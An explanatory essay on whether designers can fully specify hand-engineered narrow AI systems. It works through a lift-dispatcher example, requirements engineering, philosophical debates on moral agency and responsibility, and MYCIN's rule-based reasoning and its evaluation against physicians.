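# Can Designers Fully Specify the Goals and Values of Narrow, Hand-Engineered AI Systems?

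## What is a hand-engineered narrow AI system, and what would complete specification mean?

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) is software for one task or a small family of tasks, such as dispatching lifts, checking drug doses or playing chess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with general-purpose AI, which can perform many different tasks. Many narrow systems learn their behaviour from data, but in others people write all of it, including the goal.

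One view is that a hand-engineered narrow AI system is a human skill turned into code. On this view, the system has no values of its own because engineers chose its goal, and the engineers are responsible for what it does. How far this view holds depends on how much engineers can write down about the task, the world and what matters in it. It also depends on what "fully specified" means, since the phrase has at least three senses.

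### Hand-engineered and learned systems

In a hand-engineered system, people write the rules, the world model and the objective themselves instead of fitting them to data. The world model is the part of the program that represents its surroundings and how they change. The objective is the quantity the program is written to maximise or the condition it is written to achieve. Hanssen and Nichele (2019), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Demarcations*, use "symbolic AI" for the broader tradition of encoding knowledge as symbols with rules for manipulating them. They add that such systems are easier to study and explain than artificial neural networks.

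The simplest form of hand-engineered system is the if-then rule. Fisher's *What do we want from AI?* traces rule-based decision-making back to the Sumerian Code of Ur-Nammu of about 2100 BC, which required a witness shown to be a perjurer to pay fifteen shekels of silver. A drug-dose checker can use the same kind of rule, showing a warning if the daily dose exceeds the limit for the patient's weight. An expert system has many such rules and a general program that chains them together, so that the conclusion of one rule can satisfy the condition of the next. Engineers usually obtain the rules by interviewing specialists.

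Planners and search programs leave more of the work to the machine. For a planner, engineers describe the available actions, what each one requires and what it changes, and then state a goal. The program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ramalingam, Raghunathan and Nikovski (2017) report in *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* that researchers have described lift scheduling this way for buildings where passengers enter their destination before boarding. A traditional chess program looks several moves ahead and rates each position with a formula its programmers wrote, for instance nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. People wrote the planner's actions and goal and the chess program's formula, but either program can still produce a plan or a move that none of them had worked out. Engineers can therefore write a system by hand without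 foreseeing what it will do, even if nothing in it learns.

A learned component gets its behaviour from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure fits to data or adjusts by trial and error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says most AI models today are of this kind, but hand-written control is still common in machinery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* says typical industrial robots follow completely defined scripts with no learning or reasoning, and does not count them as AI. It puts new installations at around 500,000 a year, based on 2019 figures. The boundary between AI and other software is partly a matter of convention. Fisher concedes that some of what he calls AI may be just computer algorithms, and European Union law has its own definition of the boundary between rule-based software and AI.

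### A lift dispatcher

The running example is a small hand-written lift dispatcher for a building with eight floors, a lobby at floor 1, and three lift cars. A passenger presses an up or down button on the landing (a hall call), then a floor button inside the car (a car call). The dispatcher's inputs are these button presses and sensor readings of where each car is. Its state, meaning what the program stores between inputs, consists of each car's position and direction, the stops each car still has to make, and the hall calls still waiting. In plain words, the program runs as follows.

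```
1  a car takes 2 seconds to travel one floor
2  a stop takes 6 seconds
3  wait(car, call)  = 2 x floors the car travels before it reaches the call
                    + 6 x stops it makes on the way
4  delay(car, call) = extra seconds the new stop adds for people
                      already waiting for that car
5  cost(car, call)  = wait(car, call) + delay(car, call)
6  on a new hall call: give it to the car with the lowest cost;
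   if cars tie, choose the one with the lowest number
7  a car keeps its direction while it has stops ahead, then turns round
8  a car with no stops left returns to floor 1
```

Lines 1 to 4 are the world model: two claims about how lifts move and two predictions built on them. Line 5 is the objective, and lines 6 to 8 are rules that turn the predictions and objective into movement. Line 5 represents mean waiting time, although it does not mention a mean. If *n* calls are waiting, with waits *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the mean is (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)/*n*. Giving a new call to a car adds exactly that car's cost to the sum, and *n* is the same whichever car goes. The car with the lowest cost therefore gives the lowest predicted mean, with earlier assignments held fixed.

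Suppose someone on floor 2 presses the down button. Car 1 is at floor 3, on its way up to let a passenger out at floor 5. It must travel two floors up and three down and make one stop, so the caller would wait 10 + 6 = 16 seconds. Nobody else is waiting for car 1, so its cost is 16. Car 2 is at floor 7, on its way down to collect someone in the lobby. It would reach floor 2 in 10 seconds, but the stop would delay the person in the lobby by 6, so its cost is also 16. Car 3 is at floor 6 and must first go up to floor 8, which makes its cost 22. Cars 1 and 2 tie, and the dispatcher sends car 1. The two people wait a total of 28 seconds either way, but the tie-breaking rule, which a programmer may have added for tidiness, determines which of them waits longer.

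Real elevator systems use the same kind of formula. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet, 2025) describes a rule-based algorithm that many ThyssenKrupp elevators still run. For each car, the algorithm adds together the new passenger's estimated time to destination and the delay for every passenger the car is already serving. It then assigns the call to the car with the lowest total.

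The same researchers also trained a neural network to assign lifts, using a simulation of a university building in Amsterdam with six lifts and fifteen floors. Over 10 million steps, the network learned to assign a value to each of 41 possible responses to a call (every choice of one, two or three cars). In simulation it beat the rule-based algorithm by about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10%. Nobody could point to a line in the trained network that does the job of line 3 or line 5 above. But people did write the rewards used in training, such as a penalty for every moment a passenger waits, and the researchers balanced them against each other by hand. A system can therefore learn its behaviour even when people write its objective by hand.

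### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

The dispatcher's code concerns signals and numbers, while the building's owner cares about people getting upstairs. Software engineers have a precise vocabulary for the distance between the two. A requirement is a statement of what people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. A specification is a statement of how the system must behave at its inputs and outputs. A domain assumption is a claim about the world on which the designers rely and which the system does not itself make true. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, where the last of these has the name "environment assertion", writes the relation between them as

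*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which reads: from the domain assumptions *E* and the specification *S*, one can deduce the requirement *R*.

Jackson illustrates the deduction with a lift. The requirement is that a rising car should stop at the floor. The program can only switch the motor and read a sensor, so its specification is to run the motor upward until the floor's sensor comes on, then switch the motor off. Two of the domain assumptions are that the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If both are true and the program reacts at once, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough. If the brake wears until the car travels 10 inches after the motor stops, the program still meets its specification, but the car stops 1.75 inches above the floor.

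In the dispatcher, lines 1 and 2 are domain assumptions that the programmers copied into the world model. The figure of 6 seconds per stop is accurate only while passengers behave as expected. Ramalingam and colleagues point out that holding the door for a late arrival is enough to make an assignment worse than its alternatives.

### Three senses of "complete"

A specification is *complete for behaviour* if it fixes an output for every input the system can receive. Once a programmer has turned the eight lines into running code, the dispatcher meets this standard, as does every other deterministic program (one that always gives the same outputs when it receives the same inputs in the same order and at the same times). The code is itself a specification, and it determines everything the program does, including how it breaks ties nobody considered and when it crashes. Eight floors give 14 hall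 buttons, since the lobby and the top floor have one each. With all 14 lit, there are 3¹⁴, or 4,782,969, ways to share the calls among three cars. The code determines which one is used in each situation, though nobody has gone through the situations one by one.

A trained network with frozen parameters can be complete in this sense too. The Amsterdam network always picks the response with the highest value, so the same state always leads to the same choice of cars. If "fully specified" means complete for behaviour, both hand-written and learned systems can be fully specified, but we can't conclude anything from that about anyone's goals or values.

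A specification is *complete for purpose* if, together with true domain assumptions, it guarantees the stated requirements. This is the standard in Jackson's formula. Pamela Zave, who developed the framework with him, writes that the standard lets engineers determine exactly when requirements engineering is finished. Suppose the owner requires a mean wait below 30 seconds over the working day. The dispatcher's code cannot guarantee this without an assumption about how many people arrive and when, and a conference that lets out at noon can make that assumption false.

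The objective in line 5 also differs from the requirement in ways that debugging would not reveal. It covers only people who have already pressed a button. *Marginalizing Out Future Passengers in Group Elevator Control* (2012) describes a case where this matters. Sending a slightly slower car from higher up, and leaving another at the lobby, makes the present passenger wait a little longer but can save later arrivals much more time. Line 5 also counts calls rather than people, because an ordinary lift system has no information about how many passengers are waiting on each call. Mean wait per call is a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of what they care about.

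Some requirements have no adequate specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a floor request if the passenger who made it gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but conventional lift equipment does not identify individual passengers, so no program connected to it could satisfy the requirement. The customer would need different equipment.

Completeness for purpose is always relative to the written requirements, and designers can make it easier to reach by requiring less. For an elevator system, guaranteeing that "some car eventually comes" is far easier than guaranteeing that one comes within 30 seconds.

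In the third sense, a specification is *complete for values* if the stated requirements capture everything that matters morally in every situation the system will meet. A dispatcher could keep the mean wait below 30 seconds every day while a wheelchair user on floor 6 repeatedly finds the cars full, or while people on floor 8 regularly wait four minutes. The rule that sends idle cars to the lobby is normally harmless but becomes dangerous when the lobby is on fire. The owner can add a requirement for each of these cases, as lift engineers do for fire. But to be complete for values, the list would have to cover even situations that nobody has met yet, and there would have to be some answer to people who disagree about what belongs on it. Whether mean waiting time was a good quantity to choose is part of the same problem.

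### The view as an argument

The view that engineers fully determine a narrow system's goals and values can be set out in steps, each with its own kind of evidence.

1. People can codify the skill, which means expressing a human ability as explicit rules or procedures that a machine can execute. Attempts to extract experts' knowledge, and research on skills that people cannot put into words, bear on this.
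2. People write the world model and the objective. Program proofs, accident reports and cases where a proxy came apart from its purpose show how much of either they manage to write.
3. The system therefore has no values of its own. This turns on philosophical argument about what it takes to have a value.
4. Moral agency therefore lies with the programmers, and responsibility with it. Theories of agency bear on this, and so do studies of how teams write software and who controlled what when harm occurred.
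5. The programmers therefore carry particular duties. The evidence here comes from law, professional codes and the record of engineering methods that reduce harm.

For step 4, a moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can rightly praise or blame. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) supports this part of the view by proposing that ethical analysis should consider the agency of people, not of AI systems. By contrast, *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) argues that a system has moral values embedded in it if it ranks its options by moral desirability and acts to bring about the better state of the world. The paper allows that the ranking may come from an expert system, so its argument also applies to hand-written programs. Floridi and Sanders go further, holding that AI systems can be moral agents because they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable,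 as *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) reports.

Even someone who rejects both positions still has to show that the people who wrote the system are responsible for it, and there are two known difficulties in doing so. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person had enough control or knowledge to be fairly held responsible. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible when many people contributed to an outcome.

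If step 2 refers only to completeness for behaviour, it is true of every deterministic program and gives little support to the steps after it. The programmer who wrote "choose the one with the lowest number" did determine the longer wait on floor 2, but she may never have pictured anyone waiting there. Holding her responsible for that wait also requires arguing that she foresaw it or should have.

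## Why would moral agency lie with the programmers and not the system?

The view that moral agency lies with the programmers combines two claims: that the program is not a moral agent, and that the people who wrote it are responsible for what it does. These claims are independent, and several philosophers accept one without the other.

Both claims depend on what it takes to be responsible for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. She must have known, or been able to know, what her action might lead to. And she must have been free to act differently.

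### From coder to creator

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the clearest statement of why programmers are responsible for their programs, although the paper is about machines for which he thinks nobody can be held responsible. With ordinary machines, responsibility lies with whoever had control. An operator who runs a machine as the manufacturer specified is responsible for the results, because she knows from the operating manual what the machine will do and so has control over it. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because people don't expect candles to explode.

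The traditional programmer, whom Matthias calls a coder, controls every detail of the program. She writes it statement by statement, and she can inspect and change any line. She can explain how it works, and someone else can check the explanation. Matthias concludes that "errors are always errors of the programmer, not errors of the program". The coder can always find and fix them, and others can rightly hold her responsible if the program misbehaves. The eight-line lift dispatcher seems to be a perfect example of such a program.

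Programmers then lose control gradually as their techniques change:

- In an expert system, programmers may not know the order in which the program applies their rules, but they can still read each rule and correct it.
- In a neural network, the knowledge sits in a matrix of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. The designers can only test how the network behaves.
- In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, learning can continue while the system is in use. Even if designers can prove that it will eventually reach the best behaviour, it will make errors on the way, and they have to permit them.
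- In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program itself, so machine-generated code comes between the designers and their product.
- An autonomous agent, such as a space vehicle or a program that indexes the internet, acts out of its designers' sight. They may hear of a fault long after it happens.

By the end of this progression, the coder has become what Matthias calls a creator of "software organisms". Part of the control she gives up passes to the environment in which the machine keeps learning.

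Matthias also gives the example of an adaptive lift system that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting at considerable financial cost. The system had adjusted its own parameters to the building's traffic, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for it. Nobody else had enough control either, and Matthias calls this kind of case a responsibility gap.

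The argument assumes that responsibility for an outcome requires control over that outcome. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate matter. He also argues that knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. He seems to dismiss this knowledge too quickly. A company that knows a few of its lifts will strand people has decided to run that risk, and people regularly blame each other for knowingly putting others at risk.

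His description of the coder is also overstated. The programmer who wrote the dispatcher has complete control over the code but can only partly foresee how it will behave. And some failures, like that of the lift with the worn brake, are not caused by errors in the program.

### A table that can rewrite itself

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, consider a similar loss of control but reach a different conclusion. They ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. Their main tool is the level of abstraction, an idea from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. A level of abstraction is the set of features someone chooses to observe when describing a system. They compare the user's level with the designer's for agents whose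 behaviour is set by a table.

To illustrate the comparison, suppose the lift dispatcher's designer replaces the rule that sends every idle car to the lobby with this three-row table.

| Time of day | Where an idle car waits |
|---|---|
| Morning | Floor 1 |
| Midday | Floor 1 |
| Evening | Floor 8 |

A table is unmodifiable if the program cannot alter it. A lift may send a car to floor 8 every evening because its designer typed a row telling it to into such a table, though a passenger who finds the car waiting may think the lift has learned when people go home.

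Suppose the program can change the right-hand column. Every Sunday it counts the past week's hall calls for each period and enters the floor that had the most. If a conference on floor 5 produces 40 midday calls there, against 25 on floor 1, the midday entry changes from 1 to 5. The designer wrote the rule that produced the 5, though not the 5 itself, and she knows the entry will always be one of eight floors.

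A fully modifiable table gives the program even more freedom. It could add rows and replace the counting rule. After a year, the table might have a row for Friday afternoons, and the program might choose floors by the longest wait instead of the number of calls. The designer would have to look at the table to know its contents.

For the unmodifiable table, Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that the agent is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. At the designer's level, the fixed table distinguishes the machine from a human being. For the fully modifiable table, they suppose that the agent can learn, has a kind of intentionality, and meets every condition that Floridi and Sanders set for moral agency. Even then, they argue, the designer retains strong moral responsibility.

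One reason may be that the lift's designer chose to let the program rewrite its own rules when she could have confined it to the right-hand column. She also wrote its starting table and judged it ready for use. Nothing the program does afterwards undoes those decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, make a similar point with a drunk driver. The driver may be too impaired at the moment of the crash to meet the conditions of responsibility, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink too much beforehand.

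Much of the disagreement with Matthias is therefore about which act to examine. He looks for someone who controlled the executive's wait, while the case for strong responsibility rests on the earlier decision to build and release the system. But that decision makes the designer blameworthy only if she could have known it was dangerous, as the driver could. "Full" responsibility seems too strong even for the unmodifiable table. If the owner turns floor 8 into a storeroom and never asks for an update, an idle car will wait there every evening, and the owner will share the blame.

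### What the program lacks

The arguments so far concern the designer. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), gives the best-known argument that the program itself is not a moral agent. She takes five conditions for action from contemporary philosophy:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
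3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can harm or help.

Johnson thinks that computers meet all of these requirements except mental states. The dispatcher fits her account well. Its cost calculation is an internal state that causes a motor to run, which moves the car and makes a person on floor 2 wait longer.

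Johnson stresses the intending to act. In her example, John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John picks up a gun and shoots her. According to Johnson, the difference is that John freely formed an intending to act. A computer has no such freedom. She responds to the objection that some computers are non-deterministic by saying that nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

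That reply would justify suspending judgement, but Johnson concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. She also relies on a non-deterministic freedom that she admits is "somewhat mysterious", and philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism will not accept that responsibility requires it. The dispatcher also fails to qualify as a moral agent on less demanding accounts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett thought many computers already had beliefs and desires, in the sense that attributing these to them helps people predict what they will do. But he thought a morally responsible system must also be able to reflect on its own mental states, and nothing in the dispatcher's eight lines does that.

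Johnson does not think computers are morally neutral, however. She calls them moral entities, though not moral agents. Designers make them ready to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and she calls this readiness the artifact's intentionality. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded.

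Johnson extends the point to a program that breaks into computers and learns better techniques as it goes. Its designer and user may not know precisely what it does, but she says this "makes no difference", because it only means that they are taking risks with consequences they cannot foresee. Unlike Matthias, who treats unpredictability as a reason to excuse the designer, she thinks it is why the designer should be careful. She also considers the people who deploy a system part of every action it performs, and she wants moral evaluation to cover designer, artifact and user together.

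A classification James Moor proposed in 2006 helps in judging whether writing ethics into a program brings it closer to moral agency. An implicit ethical agent has its developers' ethics in its design, as when a cash machine has strong security to protect people's accounts. An explicit ethical agent uses an ethical model, such as a utilitarian one, to work out what would be right. A full ethical agent can make ethical judgements and justify them, much as people can. In a later Philosophy Now article, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor places ethical impact agents, whose actions simply have ethical consequences, below these three.

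The dispatcher is currently an ethical impact agent. A rule that keeps cars away from a burning floor would make it an implicit ethical agent. To make it an explicit one, the programmers would have to write down, for instance, how many short delays outweigh one long wait, and have the program derive its assignments from that. They could do this by hand. Moor suggests that the best way to give robots ethical knowledge may be a large traditional script that selects the relevant information and processes it into judgements. So a hand-engineered system can be an explicit ethical agent.

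Even if a system reached that class, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that people would still hold its designers and deployers responsible, because designers choose the ethical framework in advance. Winfield, in *How ethical is your ethical robot*, describes the step from impact agents to implicit agents as relatively small, the step to explicit agents as much bigger, and the gap from there to full ethical agents as huge. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker "agents" are not agents at all.

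In 2018 work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joanna Bryson defines a moral agent as "something deemed responsible by a society for its actions". By this definition, a society could decide to treat some computers as moral agents, and she thinks people may well be able to build machines with the relevant capacities. But people make both the machines and the ethical frameworks, so they have a choice, and she sees no coherent reason to create artificial agents that human beings would have to compete with. This amounts to a case for keeping robots as tools that people are responsible for. Because her argument is a recommendation and does not depend on what machines lack, a more capable machine would not refute it. It does not settle which people should be responsible for the tools.

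### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders reach the opposite conclusion about agency because they require much less of an agent. A system must respond to stimuli by changing its state (interactivity), be able to change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states, which they call "mind-less morality". An observer judges such an agent by setting a threshold on something observable, such as a maximum wait of four minutes for a lift. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it.

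Floridi and Sanders support this with a thought experiment about two carers in a hospital, one a human and the other a machine. One kills a patient and the other cures her. Both reacted to the patient's condition, chose among several courses of action and adjusted their procedures based on experience. Someone who can observe only this behaviour cannot tell which carer is the human. If the human counts as a moral agent on this evidence, it is hard to see why the machine does not. The obvious objection is that the observer doesn't know whether either carer understood what it was doing, which is what matters. Floridi and Sanders respond that nobody has direct access to another agent's mental states, and that these become relevant only when the question is responsibility.

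Whether a system counts as adaptable depends on how much the observer can see. One of the paper's examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes. Each box stands for a position in the game and contains coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the machine's move. After the game, the operator removes beads for the moves that led to a loss, or adds beads for those that led to a draw or a win. Someone who watches many games sees the machine get better at choosing moves. If observers can also look into the boxes and read the instructions, they see a fixed rule for adding and removing beads. The machine is adaptable, and therefore an agent, only for the observer who sees just the games.

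The lift dispatcher responds to buttons, and it can change state without a new press, since a car with no stops left returns to the lobby. But its rules never change, so at the designer's level it is not an agent even by these undemanding criteria. The argument therefore gives little reason to call a fixed, hand-written system a moral agent. The version that updates its table every Sunday would be an agent at the passengers' level but not at the designer's. It is odd for moral agency to depend on who has read the source code. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* also finds difficulties in how Floridi and Sanders use the three criteria.

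Floridi and Sanders separate agency from responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they compare artificial agents to dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can save a life, and another dog can destroy someone's property, but people correct or punish dogs without holding them morally responsible. Similarly, people can hold a program accountable by modifying or deleting it. Floridi and Sanders see this as an advantage because people would no longer feel forced to find a responsible human no matter what. Johnson sees it as a danger because treating the program as an independent agent draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it. Somebody still has to decide who will modify or delete the program and who will make amends.

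Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, offers a way to recognise the moral influence of artifacts without this cost. He notes that philosophers began to call artifacts moral agents to explain their moral role in society and to clarify the responsibility of engineers. He proposes calling them moral factors instead, meaning things that help to shape moral outcomes without being agents. The dispatcher's tie-breaking rule is a moral factor because it settles which of two people waits longer, and the building's staircase is one because it determines who can manage without the lift. The term "moral factor" fits hand-written systems better than "moral agent" does, though an analysis of moral factors still needs an account of who is responsible for them.

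### Does being designed rule out responsibility?

On this view, the system is not a moral agent because people wrote its objective. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have defended a principle that would justify this inference. *Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen, 2025) reports their view that artificial agents cannot be responsible because they are designed, which makes them like manipulated humans, who are not meaningfully in control of their actions. If a neuroscientist secretly implanted in a man the desire to steal and the habits of thought that led him to act on it, many people would hesitate to blame the man, even though he was doing what he wanted to do. A programmer seems to have the same relation to her program as the neuroscientist has to the man.

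Gudmunsen rejects the analogy and argues that no mainstream theory of responsibility rules out responsible designed agents. On some theories, responsibility depends only on an agent's present capacities, such as the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and not on how the agent acquired them. Other theories also require the right kind of history, for example that the agent has had a chance to examine and revise the values it started with. A designer could in principle build an agent that meets this requirement too.

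Another objection is that nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing. If getting one's capacities from outside ruled out responsibility, humans would not be responsible either. A defender of Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that parents do not select a child's goals one by one, whereas an engineer may write a system's objective in a single line. That difference is real, and it is greatest for hand-engineered systems. But this answer makes the system's fixed, narrow objective the obstacle to responsibility, rather than the fact that it was designed.

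The dispatcher fails to qualify as a moral agent under either kind of theory because it cannot recognise a reason or reconsider its objective, not because people designed it. The view therefore reaches the right conclusion about systems like the dispatcher, but "people wrote it" is a weak reason for that conclusion and may not support it for every system that people could build.

The comparison with manipulation also does not show that programmers are to blame. The neuroscientist is responsible for the theft because he planned it, whereas programmers rarely plan the harm their programs cause.

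### From "not the system" to "the programmers"

Even if the dispatcher is not a moral agent, its programmers are not necessarily responsible for what it does. Matthias describes a case in which a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm obscures the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. In this version of the case, the vehicle does not learn or decide anything, so it is certainly not a moral agent. Yet Matthias says that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost. So there can be harm for which nobody is responsible even when the machine does not learn.

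If the machine is not responsible, someone other than its programmers may be. Matthias begins from the traditional rule that the operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified. Under that rule, if a lift's program meets its specification, the first candidate is the building's owner. If the car stops too high because the brake has worn, the firm that should have maintained the brake is a better candidate than the programmer.

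The inference also needs the premise that the programmers helped to cause the harm, were free to prevent it, and knew or should have known that it might happen. Whether this is true depends on the case. Suppose an elevator car makes its last stop at floor 6 and a woman steps in. Before she presses a button, the doors close and the car, following its rule for idle cars, takes her down to the lobby, which is on fire.

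The programmer who wrote that rule helped to cause the harm. So did the owner, who never connected the fire alarm to the lift, and whoever started the fire. The problem of many hands therefore arises even here. But if a maintenance firm had replaced the programmer's rule with its own before the fire, the programmer would have contributed little or nothing to the harm.

The programmer's freedom can also vary. Perhaps she asked for a fire signal and the owner refused to install one, so no program connected to the lift could have detected the fire. She could still have warned the owner or declined to write the controller. If refusing would have lost her the job, she might deserve less blame, but she still had a choice. Donald Gotterbarn, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, observes that developers can too easily use their small part in a large organisation as an excuse.

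The condition of knowledge is harder to judge. Gotterbarn describes a programmer whose task was to move an X-ray device up and down a pole to whatever height a technician set. He did this without considering that a patient might be underneath. A technician set the device to tabletop height while a patient was still on the table, and it crushed the patient. The programmer had written the code that moved the device and could easily have worked out its effect on anyone below if he had thought about it. Gotterbarn holds that the programmer had a moral duty to think about it, even if the law did not require him to.

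Other failures are harder to foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, when such programs were relatively new. It spread much faster than he expected. Today his surprise would not excuse him, because everyone in computing knows about worms, but at the time it was less clear that he had been negligent. What a programmer should have known depends partly on what her profession has learned. Lift engineers have long known about fires, so the programmer who wrote the rule for idle cars would have a poor excuse if she had never thought of one. She would have a better excuse if the failure came from a combination of calls and faults that no engineer had met before, even though she wrote every line of code that produced it.

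## Can a skill be written down as rules?

A rule that sends idle lifts to the lobby is easy to put into words, but the view that a narrow AI system is a human skill turned into code must also hold for skills that are harder to describe, such as choosing a drug for an infection or judging a chess position. To hand-engineer a system with such a skill, people must understand the skill exactly. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes a 1958 remark by Friedberg, an early AI researcher, that people must either understand an activity so exactly that they can tell a machine how to do it, or build a machine that can do it without precise instructions.

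### Why narrow tasks suit written rules

Exact understanding is easier for a narrow task, because the program receives few kinds of input and people can check its results. For a game like Connect Four, engineers can describe every possible input and prove that a program plays as well as possible. The lift dispatcher would be harder to prove optimal, but it only receives button presses and car positions, and waiting times are easy to measure.

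Designers can also make a skill easier to codify by changing the task. Lifts used to have human attendants, who could see that a passenger was on crutches and hold the door for longer. Now passengers press call buttons themselves, so the lift doesn't have to recognise them. The program that dispatches the lift contains only the part of the attendant's skill that was still needed after this change.

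Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is performance at a particular task, while intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it started with and the experience it needed. Suppose an engineer works out how to solve an IQ test puzzle and writes the solution as a program. The program gets the right answers, but according to Chollet "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". He compares the program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

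Chollet thinks people overlook this because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably learn many other things. But a chess program doesn't have to learn anything if its programmers write the knowledge into it.

Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Marvin Minsky's older definition counted a machine as AI if it performed tasks that would require intelligence in a human, so a hand-written chess program easily qualifies. But the view of narrow AI as codified skill requires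 only the claim that the program's skill came from people, which someone who prefers Minsky's definition can also accept.

The claim can be true even of cases the engineer never considered. If she writes fixed rules for classifying images and they work on images she has never seen, they work because of her understanding.

### How an expert system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN was an expert system that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, describes how it worked. The original version had 200 rules, and the number grew to almost 500 by 1978. One of them runs roughly as follows:

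```
IF    the organism's stain is gram-negative, and
      its shape is a rod, and
      it is aerobic
THEN  there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it
      belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae
```

The Enterobacteriaceae are a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true) that indicates how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. The expert who supplied the rule also supplied this number.

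In Shortliffe's example, the program has a certainty of 1.0 that the stain is gram-negative, 0.8 that the organism is a rod and 0.6 that it is aerobic. It takes the lowest of the three as its certainty that all the conditions hold, then multiplies by the rule's own certainty factor:

min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5, the program adds half the remaining distance to 1, which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. If the certainty that the organism is aerobic had been 0.2 or less, the program would have treated that condition as false and not applied the rule.

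The program finds the rules it needs by working backwards from a goal. To recommend a treatment, it must establish whether any organism requires treatment. Under one rule, organisms associated with significant disease require it. Under another, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can establish which part of the body the sample came from, so the program prompts the physician for it.

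Anyone who knows some medicine can read the rule about Enterobacteriaceae and disagree with it, which is an advantage of codifying a skill this way. But even a readable rule includes decisions that were never part of the expert's skill. Physicians do not ordinarily multiply certainty factors. MYCIN's developers chose that arithmetic, and Shortliffe says they selected the 0.2 threshold empirically.

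### Testing MYCIN against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether the rules captured enough of the skill to be useful. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed a treatment for every case from the same written summary. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions per case.

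Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated the prescriptions. They first wrote their own recommendation for each case, then judged each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the specialists did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
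|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
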